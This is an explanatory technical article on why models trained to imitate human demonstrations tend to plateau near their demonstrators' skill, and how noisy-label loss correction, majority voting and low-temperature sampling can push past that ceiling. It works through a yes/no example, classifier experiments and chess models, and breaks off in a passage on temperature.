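# When Human Demonstrations Limit What a Trained Model Can Do

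## Imitation training and the errors it copies

Imitation training teaches a machine-learning model a task by adjusting the model until it gives a high probability to examples of people doing the task. Each example is called a demonstration. It may be a label on a photograph, a move in a recorded chess game, a summary written by a contractor, or the path of a robot arm while a person steers it. Sometimes a weaker model supplies the demonstrations instead. For language models, the method is called supervised fine-tuning. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model that has already learned to continue text from a large corpus is then trained on prompts paired with good answers, using the same loss function.

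Models trained by imitation tend to stop improving once they perform about as well as the people they imitate. Whether a ceiling exists, and how high it is, depends on which demonstrator the model is compared with and how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) therefore overstates the limit when it describes demonstrations as an upper bound that the trained policy (the model's rule for choosing actions) cannot exceed. Another survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), makes the milder claim that the learner is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

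### An example with two kinds of question

Suppose a model learns from human demonstrators' answers to a long list of yes/no questions. On 90% of the questions, the ordinary ones, each demonstrator is right with probability 0.85, and their errors are independent. On the other 10%, the misconception questions, most people believe the same false thing, and each demonstrator is right with probability only 0.35.

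| Kind of question | Share of the list | Chance that a demonstrator is right | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.85 | 76.5 |
| Misconception | 10% | 0.35 | 3.5 |

The average demonstrator therefore scores 80%, so the demonstrator error rate, the share of demonstrations that are wrong or below standard, is 20%. Slips on ordinary questions account for 13.5 of those 20 percentage points, and misconceptions account for the other 6.5.

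### What the training loss measures

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each demonstration, take the probability q(y | x) that the model gave to the demonstrator's answer y on input x, take the logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over all demonstrations:

L(q) = E[ −log q(y | x) ]

The formula has no term for whether y is correct. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, point out that developers use this loss even when they only want an output that a checker will accept. Two models that give the recorded solutions the same probability have the same loss, even if one of them puts far more probability on wrong outputs.

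Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes" on an ordinary question whose right answer is "yes". Since 85% of the demonstrators wrote "yes", the average loss on this question is −0.85 ln q − 0.15 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.85, where it is about 0.42. A model that put 0.99 on the right answer would have a loss of 0.70, slightly more than the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers even odds. Its loss would be this high because 15% of the demonstrations say "no", and the loss on each of those is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

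The same holds for outputs of any kind. Write p for the demonstrators' own distribution, meaning how often they give each output to each input. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

L(q) = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy measures how much the demonstrators vary, and training cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) states the same identity starting from the divergence: setting aside the teacher's entropy, minimising the divergence from a teacher is the same as maximising the likelihood of the teacher's outputs. So with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent p, the best possible result of imitation training is p itself, with right and wrong answers in their original proportions.

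With finite data, theory can bound how far the model remains from the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, treat imitation under this loss as maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's behaviour, without assuming that the demonstrator is skilled or even consistent. Suppose one of N candidate models behaves exactly like the demonstrator. After n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between learner and demonstrator (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the Hellinger distance to bound the loss in quality. For any score between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score is at least the demonstrator's minus that distance.

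That inequality puts a ceiling on the learner's score as well as the floor readers usually take from it, because it holds for any score, including one minus the score of interest. With a million candidate models, ten thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the learner scores within about six percentage points of the demonstrator in either direction. A million demonstrations narrow that margin to 0.6 points. More data brings the model closer to the demonstrator, which is an improvement only while the model still scores lower.

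Evidence suggests that large models get near this minimiser. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low above a certain threshold, rescaling them would lower the cross-entropy, so training should remove the mismatch. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its rate of correct answers. They also list copying as a cause of error, because large corpora contain many false statements and models trained on them repeat some.

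In the worked example, a fully trained model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.85 on ordinary questions and 0.35 on misconception questions. If it samples, drawing each answer at random according to those probabilities, it scores 80%, the same as the average demonstrator.

### The average demonstrator, the best one and the vote

A "human ceiling" on a model's performance could mean the average demonstrator's score, the best demonstrator's score, or the score the group would get by majority vote, using the most common answer to each question. These scores can differ widely, yet people often refer to a human ceiling without specifying which one they mean.

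In the worked example, all demonstrators are equally skilled, so the average and the best are both 80%. In real groups the best is higher than the average, and so harder to beat. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a model transcends its sources only when its expected score exceeds that of every source. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs about fictional people and places written by simulated experts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held invented false beliefs about the rest. When the model sampled from its learned probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert knew. But when it always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% right with 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts. Choosing the most probable answer amounts to taking the experts' majority vote, and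 that answer was usually true because the wrong beliefs were scattered over many different answers while the right ones agreed.

A model that merely samples can score higher than its demonstrators' average when people choose what to answer. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between law and medicine, each scores 70%. If each writes demonstrations only in their own field, the model can score 90%. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and prove for two experts that it requires the better-informed one to be over-represented on the inputs where that expert is better. The model still reproduces the distribution of its data, but that data is more accurate than either person is across both fields.

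A majority vote can be less accurate than the best demonstrator. Suppose that one demonstrator is right 95% of the time and four others 60% of the time, all independently. The majority of the five is right only about 80% of the time, so anyone who can identify the best demonstrator would do better to follow that person than the majority. Gaps of this size occur, at least among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%.

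### Independent and shared errors

A majority vote among demonstrators removes independent errors, which vary from person to person, but keeps shared errors, which most demonstrators make on the same input. If five demonstrators from the worked example vote on an ordinary question, the majority is right 97% of the time. On a misconception question, the majority is right only 24% of the time, which is worse than the 35% for one person answering alone. As voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary questions and zero on misconception questions.

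Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much two judges' mistakes overlap. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. In the worked example, two demonstrators who are each wrong on 20% of the list would both be wrong on 4% of it by chance. They are actually both wrong on 6.25%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14. But about two thirds of these double errors fall on the misconception questions, which make up a tenth of the list and on which a vote among many demonstrators is almost always wrong. A low overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that demonstrators rarely make errors together on particular kinds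 of input.

Studies of language models find that their errors overlap considerably. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge true and false claims. They report an error correlation of about 0.25 for the models' text answers, with both models in a pair accepting 13.3% of the false claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These figures should not be assumed to hold for people. Still, Abreu and colleagues take it as given that non-experts often share misconceptions, which seems right.

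On a misconception question, 65% of the answers in the training data are wrong. A hard question that 65% of people answered correctly would show the same split, so a model that learns only from the answers has no basis for treating the two questions differently.

### Plateaus that are not the demonstrators' fault

A model can also level off for reasons unrelated to the quality of its demonstrations, the simplest being too little data. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a dexterous robot hand's success rate at normal speed rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations to 44% with 100 and to 100% with 297. A researcher who had stopped at 100 might well have blamed the quality of the demonstrations. Facts that follow no pattern need especially large amounts of data. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in a training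 corpus appear there exactly once, a model fitted to that corpus should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every date in the corpus is correct.

The model may also be too small to represent what the demonstrators do, or have the wrong architecture for it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model can't distinguish the two because its input is "out of" in both cases, so across the pair it must err at least half the time, however good its training text.

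Small errors also compound over long outputs. If each step is independently correct with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9% allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from this calculation but reports that real language models depart from it, because their accuracy per step changes over a long task and they sometimes repair their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

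Errors do not always compound as the formula suggests. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall need not grow with length if the total score has a fixed range, the model can represent the demonstrator, and longer tasks do not require a more complex model. When they trained imitators of a simulated walking figure on episodes of 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall stayed about the same. It grew on a bracket-matching task, where longer strings require a more complex network. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available model matches the demonstrator exactly, ordinary training can multiply a small mismatch by the length of the output.

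A model may even fail to learn the demonstrations it is fine-tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned language models' training examples into multiple-choice questions and retested the models on them after the loss had settled. Across ten datasets, the models consistently failed on about 15% of the examples. Xue and colleagues identify five causes, and only one, inconsistency within the data, comes from the people who wrote the examples. The others are missing background knowledge, conflict with what the model learned earlier, forgetting during training, and too little practice on rare patterns.

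A rough way to tell these cases apart is to collect more demonstrations from the same people or train a larger model. This should raise performance if the plateau comes from scarce data or a weak model, but it will not raise a sampling model above a ceiling set by its demonstrations.

### Two ways past the ceiling

Loss correction keeps the faulty demonstrations and changes the loss function. If the developer knows how the errors arise, in the form of a transition matrix (a table giving, for each true label, the probability of each recorded label), they can alter the loss so that training on wrong labels gives the result that right labels would have given. However, the matrix has to be estimated, and it may differ from one kind of input to another, as it does in the worked example. Related work tries to infer the quality of the demonstrations from the demonstrations themselves. *Imitating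 the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that starts from recordings of demonstrators of unknown and very uneven skill and then continues learning online. In the paper's tests, the method performed about as well as others that trained only on the optimal demonstrations.

In comparative feedback, people choose the better of two outputs instead of writing an answer for the model to copy. Training then moves the model towards the kind of output they prefer, usually through a second model that learns to predict their choices. Lambert says that, unlike fine-tuning, the comparison shows the model what a better response looks like, and what to avoid, without giving it a specific response to learn. People must be able to recognise the better output, even if they couldn't produce it themselves. A judge who shares the demonstrators' misconception will tend to prefer the wrong answer on the same questions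 they got wrong.

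## Classifiers trained on wrong labels

A classifier learns from the simplest kind of demonstration, one label chosen from a short list, so theorists can calculate how wrong labels affect it. They usually assume that a random process has corrupted some of the correct labels, and they call this corruption label noise. They mainly ask whether a learner can still find the true rule, which gives every input its correct label.

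### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, defined a model of label noise that later work still uses. Each input is drawn from some distribution and has a right label, yes or no. The learner sees the opposite label with probability η and the right one otherwise. The flips do not depend on the input or on one another, and η is below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information.

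Suppose the learner has N candidate rules, one of them true, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong on a share d of the inputs disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule is right and the label wrong. Its disagreement rate is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule is never wrong (d = 0), so it disagrees only with the incorrect labels, which are a share η of the total. Every other rule disagrees with more. If η is 0.2, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 23%. Given enough labels, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore selects the true rule, even though it matches only 80% of the labels used to choose it.

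The price is data. To tell apart two rates that differ by s, the learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/s², because the random error in a measured frequency shrinks only with the square root of the count. Here s = ε(1 − 2η), where ε is the error the learner will tolerate. Flips therefore multiply the data requirement by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is a factor of 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4, and 2,500 at η = 0.49. In full, the argument shows that

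m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 42,000 labels at η = 0.2 and 382,000 at η = 0.4.

The learner does not need to know η in advance. It can estimate η as the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules, since no rule is expected to disagree with less than a share η of the labels. Computing time is a harder problem. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for some very simple families of rules, though they give a fast method for one useful family.

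A classifier may see each input only once, so it often can't take a majority vote among several labels for the same input. Limiting the rules it can learn has a similar effect, because a rule that fits one wrong label will usually misclassify similar inputs too, and most of those are labeled correctly.

All of this depends on the flips being random. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare two models in which an adversary corrupts the data. A "malicious" adversary may replace each example with probability η, while a "nasty" adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to replace. In both models, η is essentially a lower limit on any learner's error, however much data or computing time it has. This is because corrupted data can look exactly like error-free data from a different rule, as happens when the same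 20% of inputs carry the wrong label every time. Which examples the adversary replaces can also matter a great deal to learners with limited computing time. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, and with the distribution of inputs fixed, Blanc and colleagues construct problems that such learners can solve under malicious noise but not under nasty noise, even when the nasty noise has a far lower rate.

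So the theory has always included a ceiling on performance at the labellers' error rate, but for errors that an adversary places. Human labellers do not intend to mislead, but when most of them make the same mistake on the same input, the learner is in the same position as if they did.

### An unbiased loss

Training a neural network means lowering a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, not searching a list of rules for the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The practical question is how to change that loss so that wrong labels do less harm. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives such a change for two classes from a pair of equations.

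Let ρ₊ be the probability that a true "yes" becomes a recorded "no", and ρ₋ the probability that a true "no" becomes a recorded "yes". For a given prediction, write ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no) for the ordinary losses under each label. The aim is to find new losses, ℓ′(yes) and ℓ′(no), whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label:

(1 − ρ₊) ℓ′(yes) + ρ₊ ℓ′(no) = ℓ(yes)

(1 − ρ₋) ℓ′(no) + ρ₋ ℓ′(yes) = ℓ(no)

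Solving for the first unknown gives

ℓ′(yes) = [ (1 − ρ₋) ℓ(yes) − ρ₊ ℓ(no) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

and ℓ′(no) is the same with the roles exchanged. If both flip rates are 0.2, then ℓ′(yes) = 1.33 ℓ(yes) − 0.33 ℓ(no). The model pays a third more than usual for missing the recorded label, and receives a credit for giving a low probability to the other one.

This correction removes the penalty that ordinary cross-entropy puts on a model for being more confident than its labellers are consistent. For example, if the right answer to a question is "yes" and 80% of the recorded labels are "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has an average ordinary loss of 0.93. Its corrected loss is −1.52 on each "yes" label and 6.14 on each "no" label, which averages 0.01, exactly the ordinary loss it would have if every label were right.

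The corrected loss is right only on average, and it varies more from label to label than the ordinary loss does. At flip rates of 0.4, the corrected loss for an example labeled yes is 3 ℓ(yes) − 2 ℓ(no). Natarajan and colleagues bound the resulting error. When both flip rates equal ρ, the main term of their bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ) and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data. Angluin and Laird found the same factor.

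In their experiments, the corrected loss reached 98.5% accuracy on an artificial problem with two cleanly separable classes, even with 40% of the labels flipped. On the Heart data set, which has only 270 examples, accuracy fell from 83% with 20% of the labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped, compared with 56% for always predicting the more common label.

Correction is not always necessary. If the two flip rates are equal and below one half, the true answer is still the more common recorded label, so a model that always picks the likeliest label will pick it. Natarajan and colleagues found that an ordinary support vector machine, with no correction, scored 90.8% on clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of them flipped. But unequal rates can bias an uncorrected model toward one answer. If ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, "yes" is the more common recorded label only when its true probability exceeds two thirds,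 so the model predicts "no" too often on uncertain inputs.

### Backward and forward correction

With more than two classes, the flip rates form a transition matrix T, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an input of true class i is labeled j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to use T.

Backward correction generalises the unbiased loss. It puts the ordinary losses for every possible label in a vector ℓ, then replaces ℓ with T⁻¹ℓ, where T⁻¹ is the inverse of T. For an input of true class i, averaging the corrected loss over the recorded labels means multiplying T⁻¹ℓ by row i of T. Since T T⁻¹ℓ = ℓ, the average is entry i of ℓ, which is the ordinary loss on the true label.

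Forward correction leaves the loss function alone and changes what goes into it. The model produces a probability q for each true class. Multiplying by T turns these into predicted probabilities for each recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the label actually recorded:

loss on recorded label j = −log Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the predicted mixture of recorded labels matches the real mixture. If T has an inverse, only the true class probabilities produce that match. This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction, because the corrected loss on recorded labels and the ordinary loss on true labels have the same best model but can differ for every other model.

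Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images and film reviews whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. Flipping labels evenly among the other classes did little damage, even without correction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an uncorrected network trained with 20% of the labels flipped this way scored 96.9%, compared with 97.9% when trained on clean labels. Its accuracy was 17 points higher than that of the corrupted labels.

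They then made the errors systematic. They usually labelled trucks as automobiles, cats as dogs, dogs as cats, and 3s as 8s. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they gave 60% of the images in each class the label of a single related class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data and flip rate in the affected classes | Clean labels | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
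|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer network, 60% | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| IMDB film reviews, recurrent network, 40% | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The CIFAR-100 result is the most relevant to the demonstrator ceiling. Only 40% of the training labels were right, and the most common label in every class was wrong, so a majority vote would have got every class wrong. With forward correction, the model was still only 0.1 points less accurate than one trained on clean labels. A shared error therefore need not limit the model if someone knows what the error is and can write it into the transition matrix T.

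Forward correction matched or beat backward correction in all four of these tests. In theory both should find the same model given unlimited data, so Patrini and colleagues look for the cause in the optimisation. Backward correction adds and subtracts losses with weights that can differ by orders of magnitude, whereas forward correction only takes the logarithm of a probability. In the two-class case with 20% flips, the forward loss always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, but the backward loss falls towards minus infinity as the model becomes certain of the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. In *Pumpout*, Han, Niu and colleagues (2018) identify this as a cause of overfitting, because a flexible network can keep lowering its loss by fitting individual labels. Their remedy is to reverse the training step, at reduced strength, on examples where the corrected loss is negative.

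### Estimating the transition matrix

Outside an experiment, nobody hands the developer T. The method that Patrini and colleagues use relies on "perfect examples", inputs that belong to their class beyond doubt. If an image is certainly a cat, the mixture of labels that people give it is simply the cat row of T. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction, so that it learns to predict recorded labels.
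2. For each class, find the input to which this network gives the highest probability of that label, and copy the network's whole prediction for that input into the matching row of T.
3. Train again with the corrected loss.

In practice, Patrini and colleagues usually took an input near the top of the ranking instead of the highest one. Accuracy was a median of 10 points lower with the estimated matrix than with the true one. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels flipped, using the estimate eliminated the whole benefit, which they attributed to heavy noise and having only 500 images per class.

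More fundamentally, errors of this kind can make the method confuse one class with another. If labellers swap cats and dogs 60% of the time, the images most likely to be labelled "cat" are dogs. The method then treats a dog as its perfect example of a cat, and concludes that labellers get cats right 60% of the time. More data would not help, because labellers who were right 60% of the time would produce the same labels if the names "cat" and "dog" were exchanged. Angluin and Laird excluded flip rates above one half for the same reason.

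Later methods aim to estimate T more accurately. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a student project at the University of Sydney, describes two. T-revision starts from approximately perfect examples and keeps adjusting the matrix while the classifier trains. Dual-T splits the matrix into two parts that are easier to estimate. Experts can also check a sample of labels and count the errors, which gives T directly and can reveal when the majority is wrong.

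Small errors in T do limited harm. Natarajan and colleagues deliberately misstated the flip rates by 0.1 to 0.4 on six data sets and found that most of the accuracy survived. That test scored only which label the model chose, however, and a model's probabilities can be well off before its first choice changes. If the true flip rate on some input is e and the developer corrects for a rate r, forward correction leads the model to put

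q = (1 − e − r) / (1 − 2r)

on the right answer, with values above 1 cut to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Correcting for too low a rate leaves some of the labellers' errors in place. Correcting for too high a rate makes the model overconfident in whichever answer most labellers gave.

### Diluted labels and memorised ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how many random labels a network can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies with labels drawn at random. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with 100 random labels for each clean one still scored 91% on clean test images. At that ratio, only about 11 labels in 101 are right, including those that are right by chance, and each wrong digit gets about 10. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a deep network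 scored 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

They also concentrated the wrong labels on particular classes, at 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the right label is still the most frequent for that kind of input, and the overall share of wrong labels is a poor indicator of that.

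The amount of data needed also fits the theory. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23 times as many. With α random labels per clean one, the quantity that corresponds to 1 − 2η is 1/(1 + α), so Angluin and Laird's factor predicts an increase of (51/11)², or 21.5 times. The agreement is close, but two data points are weak support for a scaling law.

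Large networks can also fail in a way that the theory for unlimited data does not cover. If each training input appears once, with one label, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and a big enough network can do this. According to Han and colleagues, a network usually learns the easy examples first, then gradually fits the hard and mislabelled ones, and its accuracy on new inputs declines. Loss correction does not remove this danger, because the corrected loss on a single example is also lowest when the model is certain of a label. The usual remedies are to stop training early, or to train only on examples whose loss is still small, on the assumption that labels with a high loss are probably wrong. The second remedy also discards correct labels on unusual inputs.

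Rolnick and colleagues largely avoided the problem. Most of their images appeared many times with conflicting labels, and no network can memorise conflicting labels for the same image. That may not be the whole explanation, since a smaller test with a different image for every noisy label gave essentially the same accuracy.

### The errors that people make

In all these experiments, researchers generated the errors at random, with probabilities that depended at most on the true class. Human errors also depend on the input itself, since a blurred truck is easier to mistake for a car than a sharp one. Angluin and Laird had already described how such errors can mislead a learner, using an example with two inputs, a and b, that should both be labeled "yes". Input a makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Input b makes up the rest, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The average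 error rate is 49.2%, which is below one half. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that says "no" to a and "yes" to b disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured real errors by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 again, with three workers for each image. The result, CIFAR-10N, gives a picture of how human mistakes overlap:

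| Labels used | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| One worker per image | about 18% |
| Majority vote of three | 9.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% |

The vote halves the error rate because many of the errors are independent. If all of them were, and the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the vote would be wrong on only about 6% of images. The images on which all three workers agreed show more clearly that some errors are shared. All three gave the same label on 60.27% of images, and that label was correct on 59.79% of all images. On the other 0.48%, or about 240 images, they all gave the same wrong label. If errors were independent and evenly spread, there would be about three such images. A few of the 240 may be mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels, but it is very unlikely that most are.

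The problem grows with finer categories. In CIFAR-100N, where one worker labelled each image, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. A classifier that always picks the most likely recorded label would therefore tend to mislabel most streetcars, even if it received many more such labels. A matrix could describe the average error on streetcars, but not which streetcars people mislabel. Wei and colleagues find that human errors vary within a class. They also find that methods for handling wrong labels perform consistently differently on human and artificial errors, and that human errors pose new difficulties.

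Images collected from the web contain another kind of labelling error. Google Research's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* describes ten data sets in which mislabelled web images replace up to 80% of the clean ones, so that researchers can vary the error rate while keeping real errors. Many of these web images may belong to none of the data set's classes, and such images probably do less damage than those that belong to one class but are labelled as another. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about half as much as when they added mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself.

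Patrini and colleagues tested loss correction on real errors using Clothing1M, a set of a million web images of clothes in 14 classes, with an estimated 38% of the labels wrong. They calculated T by comparing 50,000 checked labels with the noisy labels of the same images, so the results can't be blamed on a poor estimate of T from supposedly perfect examples. The network scored 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction, and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%, and using them to finish training the forward-corrected network gave 80.4%. The uncorrected network was about seven points more accurate than its labels, but correction added less than one point, compared with 34 on the artificial errors in CIFAR-10. Errors that depend on the image would explain the difference, and Patrini and colleagues leave open whether their method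 can be extended to such errors.

### The worked example after correction

In the worked example, demonstrators are right 85% of the time on ordinary questions and 35% of the time on the misconception questions, which make up a tenth of the list. A model that fits their answers and always chooses the most likely one gets every ordinary question right and every misconception question wrong. It scores 90%, ten points more than the average demonstrator, without any loss correction.

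Suppose the developer knows that 20% of all the answers are wrong, assumes the rate is the same for every question, and uses forward correction. The model then gives the right answer a probability q such that 0.2 + 0.6q matches the share of right answers in the data. On ordinary questions q would have to be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so q is 1. On misconception questions 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.35, so q = 0.25. A model that samples from these probabilities scores 92.5%, with 90 points from ordinary questions and 2.5 from misconception questions.

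| Method | Chance of being right, ordinary | Chance of being right, misconception | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, no correction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Choose the likeliest answer | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Correct for 10% flips, then sample | 0.94 | 0.31 | 87.5% |
| Correct for 20% flips, then sample | 1 | 0.25 | 92.5% |
| Correct for 35% flips, then sample | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Correct for 15% and 65% flips by kind of question, then sample | 1 | 1 | 100% |

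A developer who looked only at the overall score would see a 12.5-point gain and miss that the score on the misconception questions fell from 35% to 25%. The correction treats some of the minority answers to every question as slips, but on these questions the minority answers are right. It beats choosing the most likely answer only because it leaves the model's probability for the misconceptions below 100%.

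Estimating the matrix from perfect examples would not reveal the misconceptions, because demonstrators agree most on the ordinary questions. Agreement on those is 85%, so the estimated flip rate would be 15%. The last row of the table requires knowing which questions are misconceptions, and a developer who knew that could correct the answers directly. The same algebra, with the same requirement, applies to language models fine-tuned on unreliable answers and to judgments of which of two outputs is better.

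Noisy-label theory therefore predicts that a model trained on labels with independent errors needs more data but can still make fewer errors than the demonstrators. It does predict a ceiling for shared errors that T does not describe. For a model that chooses the most likely answer, the ceiling depends on how many questions most demonstrators get wrong, which their average error rate does not determine. If demonstrators are wrong 20% of the time on every question, the model can be right on all of them. But if they are always right on 60% of the questions and 51% of them are wrong on each of the others, the model is wrong on 40% of the questions, even though the demonstrators' average error rate is almost the same, at 20.4%.

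## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

Chess gives a cleaner test of these predictions than photographs do, because the model and its demonstrators can be rated on the same scale, based on the results of their games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the game points, and one rated 400 above should win about 91%. If a model learns only from players rated below 1000 and then plays at 1450, it is stronger than its best demonstrator, not just the average one.

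Developers had already noticed this effect in Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network learned from players near one rating, between 1100 and 1900 on the chess site Lichess, and plays above that level. They compare the lowest-rated network to a committee of 1100-rated players whose mistakes average out. Zhang and Malach (2024), who name this network as the main inspiration for their own experiments, report in the blog post *Transcendence* that it learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

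### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

In the research paper behind that post, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define the term as follows. There are k demonstrators, whom they call experts whatever their skill, and expert i gives output y to input x with probability fᵢ(y | x). Each training example comes from an expert picked uniformly at random, so the data follow the average of the experts:

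f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

A reward r(x, y) scores each output, and R(f) is the average reward of outputs sampled from f. The model transcends its experts if

R(model) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The ideal result of imitation training is, as before, f̄ itself. The expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

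An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three experts score 60, 70 and 80, a model that samples from what it learned from them scores 70 on average. Such a model can tie with the best expert only when all the experts are equally good.

The proof assumes that all the experts cover the same inputs and contribute equally to the data on each one. The lawyer and the doctor in the first section did not contribute equally on each input, which is how a sampling model could beat them both. The proof also scores every player on the same inputs, but in a game, a player's moves help determine which positions come next. The proof therefore applies to the choice of a move in a given position, but not by itself to the result of a whole game.

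### Low temperature as a vote

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it produces an output. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely output.

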